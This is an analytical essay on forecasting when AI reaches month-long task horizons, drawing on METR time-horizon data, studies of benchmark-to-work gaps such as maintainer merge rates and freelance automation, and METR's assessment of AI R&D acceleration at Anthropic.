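Suppose 11 models are evenly spaced over three years and typically miss the trend line by half a doubling. Seventeen months after the last model, the 95% interval is a factor of 2.1 either way for the line and a factor of 3 either way for a new model. At 131 days per doubling, the date is therefore uncertain by 4.7 months either way for the line and 6.8 months for the model.

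The interval for the trend line is the right one for an investor asking about the general pace of progress, but a forecast of when any AI will first reach a month-long horizon also needs to allow for variation between individual models, since the first to get there may be well above the trend. OpenAI's o3 was well above it, and METR calculated that o3 would have been very unlikely to land so far above the long-run line by chance (p = 0.006).

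### What the bootstrap misses

In March 2026, METR examined how much its time horizon estimates depended on choices that the bootstrap does not vary. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the upper end of the task suite and so most sensitive to those choices. The last column of the table converts each change in the horizon into a delay, assuming the horizon doubles every 131 days.

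| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on the forecast date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of tasks (already in the published intervals) | Often a factor of 2 either way | 4.3 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 2.7 months later |
| Errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | Perhaps 2.2 months later, at most 5.7 |
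| The statistical mistake corrected that month | Up to 20% shorter | Up to 1.4 months later |

The mistake was a penalty in the fitting program that favoured shallow success curves, on which a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. A strong model still passes many of the longest tasks in the suite, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time is close to the end of the data. A curve that is too shallow there overestimates that length.

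A few failures on easy tasks can also make the curve shallow. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a one-minute task, but real models occasionally do, and fitting those failures flattens the whole curve. To measure the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

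METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. To compare them, it left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and checked how well the curve predicted the missing results. The best method gave every model the same slope, which makes any one model's curve less sensitive to a few odd results. Nguyen and Fithian found the same in October, when the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over eight hours.

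The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimated that 80 percent of individual human times are within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and that 80 percent of the estimates for untimed tasks are within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR had no usable human times. These errors tend to inflate the longest task lengths. A task rated at 20 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 12-hour task than an underestimated 30-hour task, because the suite has more of the shorter tasks.

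METR couldn't remove the errors in its task lengths, so it estimated their effect by adding more. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors, measured how much the horizons rose as the errors grew, and extrapolated that relationship back to zero error. This lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but the result varied widely between simulations, and METR cautions against taking the figure literally.

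The adjustments overlap, so adding up the delays in the table would overstate the total. After METR allowed for errors in the task lengths, four different curves put Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Starting from 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours moves the one-month date from June to September 2027.

The true delay would probably be longer, because the adjustment lowers the newest points but hardly changes models older than Claude Opus 4.5, which also flattens the trend. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. A line from there to Opus 4.6 has a doubling time of 138 days if Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, and 151 days if it has a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. Together, the lower starting point and the longer doubling time make the extrapolated date almost five months later.

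### The reanalysis of November 2026

On 29 November, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that addressed the same weakness, which is that METR treats each task's human time as exact. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend. It accounted for tasks with only a few timed attempts, tasks that every person failed, and tasks whose lengths are estimates.

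The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, which moves the date in the example by at most about seven weeks over 3.8 doublings. The horizons changed much more. Their confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, and the factor-of-2.3 shift from a consistent error in the human times moves the date by five months.

Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which would bring the example date forward by about two months. METR had left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. METR's own adjustment for errors in task length lowers the horizons by a similar amount, so the published horizons may not be far off.

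### Moving the milestone

METR had two reasons for choosing a working month. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for the same task could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. New employees also begin to finish their training after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works instead of needing everything explained in the task.

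Neither reason makes 167 hours a natural threshold. A forecaster could just as well choose a working year of 2,000 hours, or require the AI to succeed 80% of the time. METR's note implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The table assumes that 80% horizons double as fast as 50% horizons, as they did in METR's original study.

| Milestone | Doublings | At 107 days | At 131 days | At 161 days | At 196 days |
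| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working month, 50% success | 3.8 | March 2027 | June 2027 | October 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | 7.2 | March 2028 | August 2028 | April 2029 | December 2029 |
| Working year, 50% success | 7.4 | April 2028 | September 2028 | May 2029 | January 2030 |
| Working year, 80% success | 10.7 | March 2029 | December 2029 | November 2030 | November 2031 |

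Requiring 80 percent success delays the forecast date for tasks of one working month by 14 months, about as much as lengthening the tasks to a working year. Making both changes delays the date by two and a half years, while the statistical interval for the doubling time shifts the date of the easiest milestone within a range of only seven months.

The 80% figures are also harder to measure. METR's success curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR's January 2026 note on limitations explains that a model that improves on very hard tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon as a result, because its curve becomes shallower.

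People also disagree about whether an 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The random-task horizon is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 21 minutes by the average-task definition and less than one minute by the random-task definition, compared with the 15 minutes METR had reported.

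Moss first thought METR was measuring success on average tasks, but withdrew this after METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons for recent AI models that were about twice as long as METR's, not many times shorter. He suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. That is plausible, since those errors are large, but the two statistical models haven't been compared in detail. On Moss's straight-line trend, a one-month horizon at 80% success arrives 20 months later for random tasks than for average tasks.

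With very long horizons, the milestone becomes ambiguous. In its January note, METR asks whether an AI has a three-year horizon if it can do a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or only if it can do the project with no help. METR's tasks don't involve working with people, so they can't settle the question. Two forecasters who agree on a three-year horizon may therefore be forecasting different events.

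### Will the trend continue?

A statistical interval can leave out most of the uncertainty in an extrapolated date, as it did in METR's original study. To forecast the date of a one-month horizon, METR repeatedly recalculated the trend, randomly varying the tasks, attempts, models, human times and fitting method. The resulting 80 percent interval was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. METR warned that the interval excluded future changes in the trend and differences between the tasks and real work, which accounted for most of its uncertainty about the date.

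A year later, an extrapolation using Time Horizon 1.1 and Opus 4.6 gave a date of June 2027, which is outside that interval. This happened because the recent pace was faster than the long-run average, a possibility the study had discussed separately. METR hadn't made a large error in measuring the old trend.

The pace could change again in either direction. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January 2026 update, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. If the doubling time in the example went back from 131 days to 196 at the start of 2027, the horizon would reach a working month in September 2027, three months later than on the straight line, and a working year in August 2029, eleven months later. The slowdown delays the nearer date less because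 most of the doublings needed to reach it would happen before 2027.

The November estimate by Kinniment and colleagues did not show the slowdown. The interval around their doubling time implies that a horizon of one working week would grow to one working month in four to ten months.

### Combining and testing models

A forecaster who can't decide between two curves can give each a weight and pool their forecasts. The spread of the pooled forecast is

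V = wV₁ + (1 − w)V₂ + w(1 − w)(T₁ − T₂)²

where

- V is the variance of the pooled forecast, the square of its standard deviation;
- V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two separate forecasts;
- T₁ and T₂ are their average dates;
- w is the weight on the forecast with date T₁.

The last term measures the disagreement between the curves. Moss's straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, and the accelerating quadratic curve reaches it in December 2029. Their 95% intervals imply standard deviations of about 7 and 11 months, respectively. With equal weights, the pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 18 months, and the disagreement between the curves accounts for nearly three-quarters of its variance. For a one-month horizon, the curves are only ten months apart, but their disagreement still accounts for more than half of the variance. More tasks and more attempts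 would narrow each forecast but might not bring the two closer together.

Moss's curves predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, so past data helps little in choosing how to weight them. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the range Moss had assumed before looking at the data, so the data contained almost no information about it.

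Scores of this kind mostly test how well a curve fills gaps between known results, but a forecast has to go beyond them. A backtest, which predicts later results from earlier ones, is closer to a test of forecasting. Epoch AI's backtest covered forecasts six months ahead, but there isn't enough history to test much longer ones. METR's record starts in 2019, so it allows at most two separate tests of a three-year forecast, and a curve could do well on both by luck. METR's original study extended the 2023 to 2025 trend backwards and found that it matched the horizons of earlier models, but this is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

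Forecasters can also update a simulation by filtering, which means running it many times with different assumptions, discarding the runs that don't match new evidence, and taking the date from the runs that remain. Lifland and colleagues did this in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. They attributed a 1.7-fold speedup to AI itself and compared the filtered result with several simpler extrapolations. All of these forecasts are for the date when an AI could replace all of a company's human researchers.

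| Method | Forecast date |
| --- | --- |
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much uplift AI gives per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

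The dates span well over a year, even though the same team produced them all in the same week. The filtered date also depends on how much evidence the runs have to match. When the team added a requirement that runs show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the forecast moved later because the remaining runs were speeding up more slowly.

Filtering works best when the new evidence was reasonably likely under the model. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent. The filtered date therefore comes from a small and unusual set of runs. Those runs could have had the right assumptions, but the model could also have the wrong structure, or the speedup estimate could be too high. At the low end of METR's range, an overall pace 1.3 times the historical rate, AI's contribution would be only about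 1.2-fold if it accounted for the same share of the acceleration. The team investigated why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

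## Why do benchmark results overstate what AI can do at work?

A benchmark task has to make sense to someone without context and produce an answer that a program can score. Much of what people do at work meets neither condition, so a model with high scores may still do a job poorly. METR expects a model's time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, which would take three years at the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling.

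### How a test differs from a job

METR's tasks have clear instructions and need little background knowledge. An employee who has to speed up a company's website may first need to find out which pages matter, who wrote them and why the last attempt failed. Someone who has worked there for years already knows these things. METR times people who are new to the task, so its comparison leaves out the advantage that experienced staff have over an AI.

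METR's original time-horizon paper lists five other differences, as Witkin recounts in *Against the METR graph*:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgments.
- No task involves working with, or competing against, anyone else.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would cost more.
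- The surroundings usually stay the same unless the AI changes them.

Mistakes on a benchmark have few consequences, which makes a given success rate look more useful than it would be at work. If a failure at work costs ten times what a success earns, an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time loses money, and it would have to succeed about 91 percent of the time to break even.

### Rating tasks for messiness

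METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task that takes a person at least a minute. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and no model succeeded more than 30 percent of the time on the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, because the messier tasks are closer to real work.

The 30 percent figure is hard to interpret on its own, because messier tasks may also be longer. It dates from early 2025, when the best models had horizons of an hour or two. A program scored even the messiest tasks, so researchers can't use the ratings to tell how much automatic scoring matters. To measure that, they have to score the same work twice, once with a program and once by hand.

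### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept, had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. Without seeing the original programmers' tests, the agent wrote code that passed them 38 percent of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 points). For a model with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, METR's success curve predicts about 44 percent on 1.3-hour tasks. So the benchmark result carried over fairly well to real projects, as long as a program did the scoring.

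METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand. None could be merged (added to the project) without substantial extra work. The table gives the share of attempts with each problem.

| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
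| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the attempts that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. But the sample is tiny, and with no successes in 15 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 18 percent. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects.

Code that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do the whole task. Such an attempt is a partial success when forecasting how much AI will speed up programmers, but a failure when forecasting when AI will replace them.

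METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers from three projects judged code that five AI models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models were released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers reviewed 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

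They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 100 percent means being accepted as often as the human-written code. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected changes for poor style, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the problem at all.

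On average, the models passed the tests on 56 percent of the issues, and the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 points lower, at about 32 percent. If acceptance rates followed a logistic curve at the pace of the benchmark's best scores in 2025, they would take about ten months to rise from 32 to 56 percent.

The share of mergeable attempts rose from zero in the first study to about half in the second, but this increase does not measure progress. The human-written changes in the second study averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the first. For the second study, METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a problem in nearly every attempt in the first.

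The models had only one try at each issue, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

Automatic scoring can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes this partly to programmers writing tests to check one particular change. METR's maintainers reviewed code that tests had rejected for 27 issues and found a valid solution for one of them. With a sample that small, the true share could be as high as 19 percent, so wrongly rejected code may offset part of the gap.

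### Work that calls for judgment

Kinniment and colleagues tested models on judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models seem to be getting better at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". Presumably METR might not use a design that is only borderline acceptable. Two ratings in words are not enough to estimate a doubling time, and the update includes only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

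Work without clear, fast feedback is also harder to train for, because reinforcement learning requires scoring every attempt. A program can test code in seconds, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. In its 2025 update, METR suggested that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if AI models can judge messy work well enough to score it themselves. The philosophy result is relevant because scoring arguments is similar to what an AI judge would have to do.

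### Witkin's critique of the human times

Witkin thinks that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's time-horizon benchmark, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. He also points out that about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the main source of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions that models may have seen in training. METR also had only about three successful human attempts per HCAST task, mostly by people it found through its staff's professional networks.

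He also objects that METR paid these people by the hour, which rewarded them for working slowly. But the fastest person on each task earned a bonus equal to their hourly rate times the average time taken. On a task averaging four hours, someone paid $100 an hour would earn another $100 by taking an extra hour but could lose a $400 bonus. The extra hour would raise their expected pay only if it cut their chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points, so it isn't clear that the scheme encouraged slow work.

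If every human time were off by the same proportion, the trend's slope would not change, but Witkin thinks the errors are probably uneven. People with the right expertise might save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. If so, the newest models' horizons are the most inflated, and the true doubling time is longer than METR's estimate.

However, some of the evidence he cites implies the opposite. METR watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent between 25 and 75 percent of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If this takes 5 minutes on both a 10-minute task and a 5-hour one, the actual work in the longer task takes 59 times as long, not 30 times, which adds almost one doubling. AI would then have progressed faster between those two task lengths than METR estimated.

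When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, METR's confidence intervals widened only modestly, though Witkin had also expected them to become enormous, and the doubling time barely changed. That reanalysis could not correct for whom METR recruited or how it assigned people to tasks. Witkin is right that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do five hours of an experienced programmer's work. But his claim that the benchmark is uninformative is too strong, because the trend has held up under most of the checks anyone has been able to run.

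### Is the gap growing?

The gap between AI's performance on checkable and messy tasks delays a milestone longer if the gap is growing. Suppose AI has a horizon of 40 hours on checkable tasks and 4 hours on messy ones, and the milestone is 167 hours. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, AI reaches the milestone on messy tasks 12 months after it does on checkable ones. If the messy horizon takes twice as long to double, the delay is 31 months.

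The best evidence for a constant gap comes from METR's original paper, which found that performance had improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. METR's 2025 update suggested that models might be improving at documentation and code quality about as fast as at writing code that works, but METR did not measure this.

The maintainers' study gives weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is widening. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the gap narrowed.

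The gap in points between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates also tends to widen as scores rise. The five models' test scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted the same share of passing changes from every model, the gap would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than it did. So there is no sign that the quality of passing code was getting worse. But if that share stayed the same, the adjusted acceptance rate would level off at around 57 percent even once models passed every test. Any further improvement would have to come from better code, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

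In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. One reason to expect the gap to grow is that reinforcement learning relies on checkable answers. A growing gap also fits Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam also argues that the gap is growing, using companies' data on their own staff's work.

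None of these studies suggests that the gap between benchmark results and performance at work is closing. The gap looked roughly constant in the data up to early 2025, but AI has since improved fastest on work that is easy to check, so the gap has more likely widened than narrowed. Adding a fixed delay to a benchmark forecast is reasonable for software work that maintainers can review and send back. Nobody has measured a trend that would show whether a fixed delay is enough for choosing research directions or designing experiments.

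## What do measures of real work say about benchmark-based forecasts?

AI does much worse on measures of real work than on benchmarks, though most of these measures also show it improving quickly. They come from trials with programmers, paid freelance projects and AI companies' own records. Forecasters can use the level of such a measure to estimate how much benchmarks overstate AI's ability to do a job, and its slope to judge whether that gap is growing.

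### Productivity trials

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with experienced open-source programmers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR reports that more recent models do speed programmers up, but the mistaken belief still matters because several later measures rely on what staff say about their own productivity.

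METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but the results were hard to interpret. Some programmers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI triples the speed on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. With AI, all ten take 7 hours 20 minutes, a speedup of 1.36. If the programmer withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show no speedup.

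Many programmers had also started running agents on several tasks at once. Someone who finishes three tasks in one two-hour session has spent an average of 40 minutes on each, but timing each task from start to finish gives two hours for each.

METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggested, so Kokotajlo used the study's figure of 1.04 only as a lower bound. The two trials, a year apart, provide one slowdown and one lower bound, which aren't enough to draw a trend line.

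### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the company Scale AI, uses 240 real projects from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include 3D modelling, architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share they accept is the automation rate. The Chinese-language news report 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives these results:

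| System | Results published | Automation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | Before July 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. Even if it had failed the other 22, its success rate would have been 14.6 percent.

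These rates are far below what time horizons would suggest. In May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. With a β of 0.6, METR's success curve predicts that a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 57 percent of 11.5-hour tasks. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and 新智元 adds that the link between human time and difficulty for AI no longer holds on these projects. The index therefore measures how far AI's software skills carry over to other work, and it can't be converted into a time horizon.

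A logistic curve through the first and last results, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches 50 percent around the end of January 2027. Some of the rise between those results came from the setup. CAIS allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other new models $50, and it credits much of the improvement to a second agent that inspected the work and sent it back for changes. If the curve goes through Opus 4.8's result instead of the last one, it reaches 50 percent in October 2027. Both curves start from 2.5 percent, which is six projects.

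Epoch AI applies a similar test to its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Hong later found that no model met the standard for an employee. The two findings are compatible because a model can earn points for the parts of a task it does well without doing the whole task as well as an employer needs.

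### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated shares that agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
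| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers still find the agents worth paying for. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some use up to $23,000 worth a day.

We can use METR's success curve to turn these percentages into rough time horizons. If we assume that every task takes the middle length for its band (2.8 or 5.7 hours), the two results for each month are enough to solve for h and β.

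| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two horizons grew at very different rates because β fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which made the curve shallower. The 80% horizons are less certain because they are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

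At 50 percent success, the time horizon inside OpenAI is doubling only a little more slowly than METR's latest estimate of once every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon will reach one working month in mid-2029, about two years later than on METR's trend. At 80 percent success, the same extrapolation gives 2041. Both dates are based on two months of data, which is too little to make either reliable.

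### Naam's comparison

Naam used OpenAI's data, and similar data that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, to argue that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong. He converted models' scores on the capability index into METR time horizons and compared them with horizons for the companies' own research work. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's internal figure.

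Those ratios of 33 and 41 compare the same models. Naam also compared the companies' figures with the best model from any developer on 1 September. That model's converted 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon must therefore be about 12 minutes, close to the 16 minutes that the success curve gives, and Google's must be about 9 minutes.

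If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI would reach any given horizon on this kind of research work five doublings later than on benchmarks, or 18 months later at 3.6 months per doubling. A 41-fold gap would add about another month. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

That argument depends heavily on requiring 80 percent success. METR's 50 percent horizons are typically about five times its 80 percent horizons, so at 50 percent success the gap with OpenAI's data would be about 15-fold and would be growing much more slowly. The appropriate standard depends on the milestone. A researcher who checks every result can use an agent that fails half the time, but a company that wants to replace the researcher needs an agent that rarely fails.

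### How much of the gap is real?

One objection is that the capability index is a poor way to estimate time horizons, since the conversion extends a line far beyond the models used to fit it. METR's direct measurements provide a partial check. In May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Mythos, and doubling every 3.6 months from there gives about six and a half hours by 1 September. The converted figure of 26.7 hours is four times that, so the ratio of 133 looks inflated. The ratio of 33 is consistent with the horizon extrapolated from METR's measurement, because 33 times 12 minutes is also about six and a half hours.

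Naam also responds to the suggestion that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could affect the comparison with the best model from any developer, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with their own index scores.

The mix of delegated tasks is a bigger problem, especially for the slope. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers were giving agents more high-level and longer tasks over time. If an agent succeeds at 80 percent of routine tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, raising the share of hard tasks from 20 to 60 percent lowers its overall success rate from 70 to 50 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or hard.

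The bias in the level of agents' success rate probably goes the other way. The rate is presumably higher on the tasks agents were given than it would be across all of a researcher's work, because researchers have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong. High-level planning, for example, was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced.

Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80% of the time, so there would be no 80% horizon to measure. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because people have completed many of them.

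If 15 percent of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, refitting the October data without them would raise the estimated 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 33. If 30 percent were impossible, the horizon would be about 78 minutes. That would be a large correction, but it would raise the horizon less than fivefold, and the gap is 33-fold.

A difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time could matter more. METR's task lengths are for skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its comparison. OpenAI uses an estimate of how long a person would take, but hasn't published enough to show whether that person is a researcher who already knows the code. If so, a task rated at 12 minutes would take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours, and the gap with METR's horizons would shrink to between two- and sevenfold.

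So Naam has good evidence of a large gap, but much less for the claim that it is growing quickly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that recent progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

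According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main public evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

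Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The absence of such models from Epoch's public index may help explain why its record was rising no faster in mid-2026 than a year earlier.

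METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data, holding progress back. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

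Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Chan and Huamani add that METR's team disagreed on some points. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer there.

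Anthropic's own estimates were similar but more cautious. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

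The figure of 1.9 is a benchmark result, so it can't show that benchmarks track real work. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. The assessment adds internal evidence about why benchmark scores were rising faster, but Anthropic redacted most of that evidence.

### From uplift to a forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. Such a system could replace all of a company's human researchers. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

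They estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which is about what one gets by attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). In the relation Todd used in the spring, a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity sped up overall progress only 1.2 times. By that relation, researchers would have to be nearly four times as productive to speed up progress 1.7 times.

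The team also extended two trends that don't come from benchmark scores. The uplift that staff report gave a date of mid-2028, and Anthropic's published data on how far AI has automated the company's research tasks gave late 2027. The endpoint for the automation data takes less guesswork to choose than one for time horizons, because AI that does all the research tasks without help has by definition automated the research.

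The share of tasks automated depends on which tasks are counted. As AI takes over the easier ones, the remaining work takes up more of researchers' time, and people may notice tasks they had not counted. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. If so, the last 10 percent of tasks could take much longer to automate than a straight-line extrapolation suggests.

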